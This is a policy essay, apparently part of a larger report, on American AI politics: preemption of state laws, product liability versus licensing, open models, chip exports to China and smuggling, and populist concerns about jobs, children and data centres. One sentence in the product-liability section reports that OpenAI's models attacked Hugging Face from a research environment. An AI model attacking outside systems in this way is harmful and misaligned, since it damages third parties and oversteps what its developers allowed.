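Like investors, many libertarians want Washington to override state AI laws. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argued for Cato that a federal framework would help only if it were a unifying statute that preempted state laws. Among investors, a16z's *Who Regulates AI* sets out a division of labour in which states deal with harmful uses inside their borders and Congress governs the national market. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the defence software company Palantir and runs the venture firm 8VC, made a similar case for a national standard. His *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups*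 discussed Senator Ted Cruz's attempt to preempt state AI laws by attaching conditions to federal modernisation funds, the kind of pressure Pye objected to.

Libertarians and venture investors differ mainly over government money and contracts. Libertarians distrust a licensing board because companies will lobby it and officials will favour their friends. The same problem arises when an agency hands out scarce computing time or chooses which startups build drones. Andreessen and Horowitz describe incumbents "wiring" the government against startups, but their remedy would give startups and their investors a reason to lobby for computing time and contracts.

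Spending on public computing power is easier to defend than spending on trade promotion. Companies tend to underinvest in basic research because competitors can use the results for free, and universities that cannot afford frontier-scale computing are unable to check frontier developers' claims about their models. Public computing power would help with both problems, whoever proposed it. Most of the gain from trade promotion goes to the companies and their shareholders.

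### Sacks and the "DMV for AI"

David Sacks brought the investors' view into the White House. He was an early executive at PayPal, sold the office software company Yammer to Microsoft, and founded the venture firm Craft Ventures. He was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026 and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still had stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied any conflict of interest. When he accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* remarked that he did not seem worried about his own regulatory capture.

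Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Sacks led the attempts to stop the June 2026 executive order on model testing, even though the testing was voluntary. In August he argued that any agency for AI would become a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said models would wait for approval while China's developers went ahead. He wrote that Amodei believed frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize".

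Sacks wrote this after Amodei had defended Anthropic on X against the investor Gavin Baker, who had criticised the company on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei argued that the effect of regulation depends on what it contains. He said Anthropic had favoured rules that exempted companies with low revenue or low training costs, and that he wanted to leave room for open-weight models. He thought AI concentrated economic power anyway, because of the computing it requires. Kahn, siding with Amodei, noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules. That comparison is weak, since opening a restaurant does not cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The DMV is an odd comparison too, because it licenses drivers, who correspond to the users of a model. Carmakers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, and regulators can order a recall afterwards,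 so even cars are regulated without a queue for approval.

### Can product liability do the work?

Sacks would rely on lawsuits instead of an agency. In September 2026 he argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline developers, who should stop asking for an approval process that would supersede that discipline (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

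He is right to warn that under an approval regime, a government's approval can become a company's defence in court. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the FDA's premarket approval of a medical device blocked most injury claims under state law. A year later it allowed a patient to sue over an FDA-approved drug, because Congress had written the drug law differently. Congress could therefore require approval for AI models and still preserve the right to sue, but it would have to say so clearly, and developers would have a strong incentive to lobby against that provision.

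American product liability law may not yet do what Sacks needs it to do. Under strict liability, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios for *Who pays when AI strays* (2026) that American courts are unlikely to apply this rule to AI makers if judges think AI is socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show that the company was negligent in its testing, monitoring or safeguards. The European Union, by contrast, treats standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026. Despite the uncertainty in American law, OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits over deaths, mental distress and public nuisance, and some lawyers think existing law can handle much of this.

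Product liability is also designed for defective products on the market. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, they were in a research environment, and OpenAI had not sold them to Hugging Face. It might sue for negligence, but product liability fits the case badly. This gap matters more for frontier AI than for toasters or cars because the most capable models spend months inside the companies that build them.

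Sacks's proposal and a16z's conflict over open models. Suppose a small company builds an agent on a free model, and the agent wrecks a customer's accounts. Ramaswamy and Perault think the company that sold the agent should normally pay and the model's developer should not. This is fair in most cases, because the developer cannot supervise everyone who uses its model. But the small company may be unable to pay, so the judgment-proof problem can arise even when the harm is far smaller than a catastrophe. Making the developer pay for all harm caused by its model's users would probably end the release of powerful open models. Liability rules lenient enough to preserve these models, which a16z most wants to protect, would therefore be too weak to replace an approval agency and would leave some victims uncompensated.

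In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, a reply to Sacks and Lonsdale, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) agrees that companies should pay for the damage they cause but denies that this is an argument against regulation. Liability and regulation can support each other, since courts can judge a company's care against a safety standard. Some senators have taken up the liability half of Sacks's case. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models.

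### Khosla, Hoffman and Thiel

Venture investors disagree about open models. Vinod Khosla, whose firm put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019, argued with Andreessen about them on X in March 2024. Khosla asked whether Andreessen would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project. He saw AI as an economic and military contest with China and thought publishing the best American models would give away the advantage. Andreessen answered that if AI resembled the atomic bomb, the security of American laboratories was absurdly poor, and China was probably already copying their work.

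Khosla owns shares in OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, so his position suits his financial interest. It is harder to tell which policy would benefit Andreessen, because his firm owns shares in both OpenAI and developers of open models. Khosla is right that publication is irreversible, and Andreessen is right that secrecy helps only if the secret is kept. But poor security is a better reason to improve security than to publish everything. Ramaswamy and Perault have some official support, because the Biden administration's 2024 review of open models recommended that the government monitor them but not restrict them. The review considered the models of that time, and its conclusion could change as open models become more capable.

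The case for withholding American models now also depends on China's own open models. If developers everywhere can download a Chinese model that is nearly as good, withholding an American one protects less and reduces American influence. If the American model has a dangerous ability that the Chinese one lacks, Khosla's argument still holds, so both men could be right about different models. *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) continues the firm's side of the argument, with Horowitz warning against a few laboratories dominating the industry.

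Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture firm Greylock, is closer to the companies that talk about safety. He was an early funder of OpenAI, co-founded the AI company Inflection and joined Microsoft's board in 2017, so he too profits when AI spreads. *Superagency*, his 2025 book with Greg Beato, argues for releasing AI to many people gradually and correcting it as problems appear. He distrusts rules that try to prevent every harm in advance, and he agrees with Andreessen on more than their quarrels suggest. But when Sacks attacked Anthropic in October 2025, Hoffman defended it as a company trying to deploy AI thoughtfully and safely. He sees a developer's caution as part of good engineering, while Sacks suspects a plan to keep out competitors.

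Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and Palantir and whose Founders Fund has invested in OpenAI, worries instead that fear of catastrophe could lead to a global tyranny. In a June 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, he did not dismiss the dangers of nuclear war, engineered diseases or AI. But he argued that frightened people will want an authority that can stop dangerous research everywhere, because one country that refuses to stop can endanger all the others. That authority would have to be a world government, he said, and nobody could escape it if it became a tyranny. Thiel described this in religious terms, as the rise of an Antichrist who wins power by promising peace and safety.

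Thiel's argument has some force against a worldwide ban on training advanced models. To enforce one, governments would have to monitor computing in every country, and whoever ran the monitoring would hold a great deal of power. The argument is much weaker against a law that makes an American company publish its safety plan. Thiel would have to show that national rules lead to global ones, but governments have regulated drugs and aircraft for decades without creating a world state. Douthat also objected that the kind of tyrant Thiel fears might use the surveillance and military technology that Thiel's own companies build.

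## National dominance and the dispute over selling chips to China

Khosla objected to open models because he thought they would help China. Dominance nationalists judge all AI policy this way, mainly by whether it keeps the United States ahead of China. They often side with libertarians and investors against new rules, because they expect rules to slow American companies. But they don't object to a strong state, and many would spend public money, direct private companies and restrict exports if it helped America win. They disagree most about whether Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, should sell to China.

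### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the White House published "Winning the Race", better known as the AI Action Plan. Sacks, science adviser Michael Kratsios and secretary of state Marco Rubio signed the introduction, which compares the contest over AI to the space race. They argued that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's technical standards and gain most from AI economically and militarily. The plan lists more than 90 federal actions to speed up innovation, build data centres and power supplies, and spread American technology abroad.

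Thierer could welcome part of this. Agencies were to look for rules that hinder AI and remove them, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend federal AI money. But much of the plan would give the government more to do:

- CAISI would test frontier models for national security risks, and examine Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda and censorship.
- The Pentagon would sign agreements for priority access to private computing power in a national emergency, and other agencies would open federal land to data centres.
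- The Commerce Department would help companies export packages of chips, models and software to friendly countries, and would explore ways of checking where advanced chips are.
- Developers who wanted to sell language models to the government would have to keep them free of "top-down ideological bias".
- Laboratories with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers.

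The rule on ideological bias comes close to what Londoño feared, because officials have to judge the opinions in a model's output. But it covers only models the government buys.

Sacks, Kratsios and Rubio wanted to sell American technology to allies and keep advanced computing power from adversaries. Hardly any dominance nationalist would object to either aim. But their plan did not specify which chips were too advanced to sell to China, and about a week before its release, the administration had told Nvidia it could sell one kind of chip there.

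### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "Situational Awareness", a series of essays published in June 2024, that a lead of a year or two might matter enormously. He expected AI to gain about as much from bigger computers and better algorithms by 2027 as it had in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and thought this could plausibly produce systems able to do an AI researcher's job. A company could then run millions of copies of them and perhaps fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. Aschenbrenner thought the country that did this first could gain a decisive military advantage.

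He also thought the leading laboratories were guarding their secrets so badly that China could steal them. He argued that a startup cannot keep out a foreign intelligence service, and that nobody would let a startup command such an important weapon. He therefore predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be leading a national project to build superintelligence, perhaps through contracts with the existing companies, and compared it to the Manhattan Project. He presented this mainly as a forecast, but he preferred it to leaving the job to startups. He also wanted a comfortable lead for safety, since a country two months ahead does not have time to stop and fix a dangerous model.

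As of December 2026, Washington has not taken over any developer. It has tested models before release and used export controls to restrict one company's models. This is the direction Aschenbrenner expected, though with much less of a plan. In its December 2026 analysis *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group judges that models cannot yet build their successors without human help but may be getting close.

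The step from faster research to military dominance is the least certain part of Aschenbrenner's argument. Automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments, and an army would still need factories to turn a discovery into equipment. A government project would also give great power to whoever controlled the government, much as Thiel worries a world authority would. Aschenbrenner later founded an investment fund that bets on the growth of AI, so he has some financial interest in others believing him.

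### Karp on what engineers owe the country

Alex Karp runs the defence software company Palantir. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), written with his colleague Nicholas Zamiska, he notes that Silicon Valley grew up on military contracts. He thinks its best engineers then wasted their talent on advertising, shopping and food delivery, while many of them refused to help the state that protected them.

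Karp's main example is Google. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company let its contract lapse. Karp argues that America's enemies will not hold back while engineers debate the ethics of military software, and that AI weapons will deter war as nuclear weapons once did. He also reasons that Google's staff, unlike the government, were not elected, and concludes that technology companies should help build what the country needs for its defence.

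Karp's point about elections works well against engineers who want to make foreign policy. It is less convincing as an argument for a general duty, because an elected government can ask for things that are unlawful or unwise, and a supplier may notice this before a court does. Karp also benefits directly if companies and officials agree with him, since defending the country is Palantir's business. Still, his argument explains why dominance nationalists find it natural to ask companies for more than taxes and obedience to the law. Nvidia has faced that expectation over its sales to China.

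### Two theories of how to stay ahead

Sacks and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, want the rest of the world to build on American chips. Most AI developers write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and switching to another maker's chips takes time and money. If foreign companies keep buying from Nvidia, they will probably stay with CUDA, and Nvidia can spend the revenue on better chips. If Washington stops the sales, Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, gains customers it could not have won on its own. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

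In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony of 3 December to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang (2026) still wanted the world's AI infrastructure to run on American technology. He added the condition that America should get the most advanced chips first and in larger numbers than anyone else. That leaves room for limits on sales to China, so he and his critics disagree partly about where the limits belong.

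The other side wants to deny China computing power. It includes most of the China hawks in Congress, several former security officials and Anthropic. In a joint Wall Street Journal article in January 2025, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued for stronger chip controls. They reasoned that advanced chips are the one ingredient of AI that China cannot easily make or copy. China has good engineers, plenty of electricity and access to published research, so every chip Nvidia sells there eases its worst shortage.

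Anthropic warns that authoritarian governments with the best models could automate repression, and that it would be "no solace" if they did so with American computing power. Export controls also suit Anthropic's business, because it competes with Chinese developers and needs huge numbers of chips itself. Nvidia's commercial interest in selling chips to China is at least as clear.

Each theory has an awkward consequence for its supporters. Sacks opposes having a federal agency approve models, but his theory requires one to approve chip sales so that only the right customers can buy. Anthropic's theory requires Washington to control what happens in data centres worldwide.

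### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most export controls. In October 2022, it began to require licences for selling advanced AI chips to China and restricted sales of the machines used to make them. Nvidia then designed slightly slower chips for the Chinese market. BIS tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia responded with the H20, which was much weaker for training models but still useful for running them.

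In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups. Close allies could buy American chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained barred. The rule also covered the weights of some advanced models. Its supporters wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. Sacks complained that it insulted friendly governments and would drive them to Huawei.

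In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it and promised a replacement. No replacement appeared for eighteen months, and according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies were unsure which parts of the old rule still mattered.

Policy on China changed faster. The administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. City Journal, a conservative magazine, attributed the reversal to Huang's lobbying of Trump. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales to China.

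Nvidia next wanted to sell the B30A, a cut-down version of its best chip, the B300. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that the B30A would be more than twelve times as powerful as the H20. It added that the chip would deliver half the B300's performance for half the price, so a Chinese company could buy two and lose very little. Trump did not approve it. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), he said he and China's president, Xi Jinping, had discussed chips at their October summit, but not Nvidia's most advanced ones.

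In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the previous-generation H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule that it would consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case.

Trump called the 25 percent a tariff, a label that matters because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The chips are made in Taiwan, so the government can charge an import duty on them if they pass through the United States on their way to China. Export controls are supposed to stop dangerous sales. Charging a duty doesn't make those sales safer, and it creates a conflict of interest because the government earns more when it approves more sales. Hawks and free-market critics can both object to that.

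### November 2026: rented chips

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, might buy the chips legally and let engineers in Beijing use them over the internet. The chips never entered China, so the ordinary controls on shipments did not apply.

This arrangement became a scandal in November 2026, about a week after the midterm elections. Leaks revealed that Huang had had a relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department had paused its inquiry into Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Huang resigned and returned within the month. He told the senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China.

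On 15 November BIS released a new rule on remote access. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, which is a remarkable thing for an agency to announce about its own regulation. The rule took effect four days later. In early December 2026 the position is roughly this:

- **Sales to China:** Nvidia may sell H200s to customers that BIS approves. Its newer and better chips remain off limits.
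- **Rentals:** Exporters need a licence for chips that they know will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain one.
- **Third countries:** Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer belongs to a qualifying American company.
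- **The Diffusion Rule:** BIS has formally rescinded most of it, including the control on model weights.

BIS defines "significant" by total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The threshold is 12 million. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that researchers use for comparison, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach it. That is a small data centre by current standards. BIS counts the capacity of linked sites together, so an operator cannot easily stay below the limit by splitting up its machines.

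The administration withdrew the Diffusion Rule as too burdensome but has ended up with a licensing system for chips that extends to Brazil. Sacks and others reject licensing for models. Dominance nationalists distinguish the two because a model licence holds back an American developer, while a chip licence mostly holds back a foreign customer. But Nvidia is also American, as are some of the firms that finance and equip foreign data centres.

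One remaining gap is that a Chinese company may build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

### The bills in Congress

Members of both parties have tried to take some of these decisions away from the president. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers a right of first refusal before Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China. The Senate added it to the annual defence bill in 2025, but negotiators removed it after Nvidia and the White House objected. The proposal was politically clever because it would give American cloud companies that want more chips a reason to side with the China hawks, but it would do little in a year when Nvidia had enough chips for every buyer.

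The Chip Security Act, from Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas, would require exporters to be able to verify where their chips are. The AI OVERWATCH Act, from Representative Brian Mast of Florida, would let Congress review chip sales to China much as it reviews arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026 with only two votes against. That month the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department clear authority over the remote use of controlled chips and could close the gap for data centres on American soil. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict their sales of chipmaking machines as America does. Nanos and colleagues listed it and the Remote Access Security Act as still pending in December.

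The Senate hearing on 3 December showed how far the two parties agree on selling chips to China. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, demanding that the door to China be "slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits by risking national security. Warren also wants to rein in AI development at home, while Scott said that sitting out the race was not an option. They can agree on chip sales because doing so doesn't require them to settle what America should do with its lead in AI.

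### How many chips China can make

Huang's and Sacks's theory depends on Huawei being able to replace Nvidia, which it is currently far from doing. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's main chip for the year, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing performance of Nvidia's B300. Multiplied together, and allowing for rounding, these ratios imply that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

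Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot fit as many transistors onto a chip as Nvidia's Taiwanese supplier, because export controls keep the best chip-printing machines out of China. Huawei also lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI calculated in its full study of Huawei's plans that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

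Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives a more concrete comparison. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite photographs of the site for Epoch AI. From the number and size of the cooling units, they estimated that the computers in four buildings could use 286 megawatts. They inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were probably there. Three of the buildings were running, with about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That was about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

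Cottier and Bye's estimate is rough, ranging from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. The American site has also kept growing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put it at 1,475,000 H100s in an update of 27 November, which would reduce Horinger to about 5.5 percent of its size. Even at the top of the range, Horinger is far smaller, but this compares only two sites. Two other Chinese data centres probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it, and China can spread its chips over many places.

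But some hawks overstate their case. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, asserts that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures. If Huawei produces a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, a hundredfold increase would take it to four times Nvidia's 2026 output. Nvidia's output would have to grow more than eightfold in a year for the claim to hold.

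The shortage weakens the warning that Huawei will take any market Nvidia leaves. Huawei cannot satisfy even its Chinese customers, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026), published in September. A government in the Gulf or South-East Asia that wants a large data centre soon has little choice but to buy American chips. Sacks's fear was a poor reason to hurry in 2025, though it may prove right in the 2030s.

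Export controls explain only part of the gap. The researcher Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese AI companies were short of money as well as chips. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Much of the effect that people attribute to the controls on finished chips also comes from the controls on chipmaking machines. Washington could in principle keep the controls on machines and relax those on chips, which is roughly Huang's position.

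### How many chips get through

China has more computing power than Huawei's chips alone provide, because Nvidia chips still reach the country despite restrictions. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. That is about five times the power capacity of Horinger's AI buildings, and Nvidia's chips do more computing per watt than Huawei's.

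Part of their evidence comes from customs records. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Some mismatch is normal, because Taiwan records where goods are shipped and China records where they were made. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. Many such servers are also ordinary ones that anyone may sell. But the machines that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average. That price is good circumstantial evidence that they were AI servers, although it doesn't show which chips were inside. Nanos and colleagues put the trade at $11 billion or more for the year.

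*Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report for the security research group C4ADS, also found that restricted chips probably still reach China, using different records. Kondi traced purchases by Chinese universities, shipments through South-East Asia, and the owners of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips. In 2025 Sacks had played down the problem, saying that AI servers are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so nobody could carry them off in a briefcase and an inspector could simply count them. The servers are easy to count, but someone has to go and do it, and a count does not reveal who is using them over the internet.

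Huang conceded in his testimony that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia had begun to act before the scandal broke. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company required partners abroad to keep 51 percent of their capacity for non-Chinese customers. Meanwhile, the black-market price of a B300 rack in China had risen to $2.8 million, which suggests that the controls do make chips scarcer and that many Chinese buyers will pay to get around them.

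Because Nvidia's chips have been smuggled into China, hawks cannot claim that existing controls have kept them out, and it is also hard for Huang to argue that the controls have forced China to do without them.

### Would China stay dependent?

The idea that customers stick with Nvidia has some support. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and buggy, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer to train on Western chips for at least a few years. They can use domestic chips when they have to, at a higher cost.

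But Chinese officials have the same information as Lutnick, and they don't want their companies addicted. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for them. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officers had orders to keep H200s out, and later that month that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large companies. China appears to be rationing American chips, taking enough to keep its AI companies going and reserving the rest of the market for Huawei. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting American chips because it wanted independence in semiconductors.

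Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the second quarter of its 2026 financial year. This is often cited as evidence of a Chinese boycott, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Washington was blocking the sales for most of that quarter, which ran from late April to late July 2025.

If Beijing will support Huawei whatever Washington does, selling chips to China mostly adds to its supply. IFP reached that conclusion about the H200 and expected sales to do little to slow China's own chipmaking efforts. It estimated that Nvidia's newer chips were only about 1.5 times better for training, so a Chinese company could match an American supercomputer by paying 50% more. CFR calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

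Dependence is also useful only if Washington can exploit it. Once Nvidia has delivered a chip, the buyer can run it for years, so stopping sales would take a long time to hurt. The owner of rented computing power can switch it off immediately. In one Rhodium Group scenario, Trump allows Chinese companies to rent American chips, but only through the big American cloud companies. That would give Washington more leverage than selling H200s, though it would also let Chinese companies train better models in the meantime.

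Selling chips to other countries does not guarantee that they will use American AI either. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that foreign data centres with American chips also help Chinese models spread. Huang can still count this as a success, since the infrastructure is American. For Sacks and the White House, it is at best a partial success, because they wanted to export the whole package.

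### What each policy might achieve by 2030

Rhodium Group compared that controlled-rental policy with a strict one, in which Washington stops smuggling, polices remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. For each policy, it estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies.

| Policy | American lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows fast |
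|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls produce a larger lead in either column. Huang would object that the policy affects which column applies, because strict controls would make Chinese production grow fast. If he is entirely right, and rentals would keep that growth slow, the American lead in 2030 is five times under both policies, but it is much larger before then under strict controls. His theory works only if the years after 2030 matter most, when a strong Chinese chip industry could keep growing and sell to the rest of the world.

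The two sides also disagree about how quickly AI will advance. Anthropic and many hawks think AI may soon speed up its own development so much that a lead in the next few years decides the contest, which is close to Aschenbrenner's view. If so, restricting chip sales would be worthwhile even if it provoked China into building its own chip industry, because that industry would arrive too late. Huang expects AI to advance more gradually. If he is right, the restrictions will make America give up years of revenue and market share for an advantage that does not last. Chip statistics can't settle this, though they do suggest that America would lose a lot under Huang's policy if he is wrong.

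Anthropic has another reason to want the controls. Amodei has called for limits on how fast companies develop frontier models, and as Rhodium Group explains, the United States could accept such limits only if China slowed down too. A lead in computing power would allow time to make models safer. Scott and many other hawks want the same lead in order to go faster, so they and Anthropic can support the same chip bill but will disagree about how to use the lead if the bill works.

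## Populist nationalists against the technology companies

Some conservatives doubt that beating China in AI would do much for Americans who lost their jobs to it. These populist nationalists judge AI policy by its effects on workers, families and communities, and they distrust the companies that build the models. The best known are Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis, and Steve Bannon, who advised Trump in his first term and now hosts the "War Room" podcast. Their allies include American Compass, a think tank that wants Republicans to side with workers, and two groups concerned with family life, the Institute for Family Studies and the American Principles Project.

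### Jobs

Hawley made most of the populist case in a speech to the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. He predicted that self-driving vehicles would put 3.5 million truckers out of work almost at once, and that factory, restaurant and bank workers would follow. He wanted the law to reserve most jobs for people. He said only humans should drive cars and trucks, sign contracts or advise on critical medical treatment, and companies should have to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine. Two months later he and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill to make large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department.

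Much of Hawley's evidence came from the industry. He cited a forecast made that spring by Amodei, a chief executive, that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. Hawley rarely takes technology executives at their word, and they have a commercial reason to make AI sound powerful. He may still be right that the number of these jobs will fall. But a rule that only humans may drive trucks would lead to more deaths if driverless trucks turned out to crash less often.

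Hawley thinks a person without work loses independence and purpose as well as wages. Economists often reply that a richer country can compensate people who lose their jobs, but that does not address his concern about independence and purpose. At a 2026 gala held by American Compass, he told Republicans they could be "the party of the boardroom" or the party of the worker and the family. Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026) reported that he took a similar message to the truckers' union, the Teamsters, that June. He also promoted his bill, which the House had just passed, to stop employers from dragging out talks with unions.

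### Children and chatbots

The populists have firmer evidence about children. Hawley pointed to internal Meta documents that permitted "sensual" chatbot conversations with minors, and to a teenager's suicide that he said ChatGPT had encouraged. In October 2025 he and Blumenthal, his partner on the 2023 licensing outline, introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors and require age checks. A year later they asked Google to explain how it marketed AI to schoolchildren, according to the St. Louis Post-Dispatch's *Josh Hawley continues push against AI companies' inroads into schools* (2026).

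DeSantis made child safety part of the "AI Bill of Rights" he proposed in December 2025. He told the story of a mother who blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal*. Martinez explains in *Mind the Gap* that the resulting bill would require companies to be open with users about AI and would give people new grounds to sue.

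A company cannot find out which users are children without checking the adults too, so age checks would require adults to give more personal information to the companies Hawley accuses of collecting too much. Rules for children's chatbots also do little to address frontier models specifically, because a fairly weak model can hold a harmful conversation. This is one reason a16z can accept some of these rules.

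### Electricity prices

A utility that builds power plants and lines for a new data centre may spread part of the cost over all its customers. DeSantis argued that Floridians would pay more for electricity and have less water in exchange for intrusive and unsafe products (E&E News, *DeSantis calls for restricting data centers*). He wanted to stop utilities from passing on these costs, end taxpayer subsidies and let local governments refuse the projects. A Florida law on data centres took effect on 1 July 2026 (Action News Jax, *These new Florida laws take effect July 1*, 2026).

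Hawley's proposals on data centres have become stricter over the past year. In February 2026 he and Blumenthal proposed the GRID Act, which would require data centres to have their own source of power. In September he proposed ending some of their tax breaks. In November, after Republicans had lost the midterm elections, he called for a national moratorium on data centres. He was the first Republican senator to do so, according to the Washington Examiner report on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. His spokesperson said the moratorium should last until Congress guaranteed that electricity rates would not rise.

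That condition weakens the case for a moratorium, because Congress could pass the guarantee instead. In Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), the strategist Matt Hasan said that AI companies should not pass their infrastructure costs on to households, but he called a nationwide halt "a blunt and economically costly response". Making the companies pay would address concerns about household bills, but not objections to the noise, the water use or AI itself.

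### The right of states to govern themselves

Hawley said conservatives who supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws were betraying federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states. He thought the moratorium could have wiped out state laws on pornography and children's online safety. Blackburn, who proposed the amendment that removed the moratorium from the budget bill, also wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law against copying a musician's voice without permission. DeSantis announced his plan a week before Trump signed his order against state AI laws.

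Their commitment to states' rights has limits. A national moratorium on data centres would overrule states that want them, and Blackburn has since drafted a federal bill that would override some state AI laws while making developers responsible for foreseeable harm. Hawley said the states should be free to act "while Congress gets its act together". That is a good reason to keep state laws for now, but a weak defence of state self-government once Congress has acted.

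### Objections to superhuman machines

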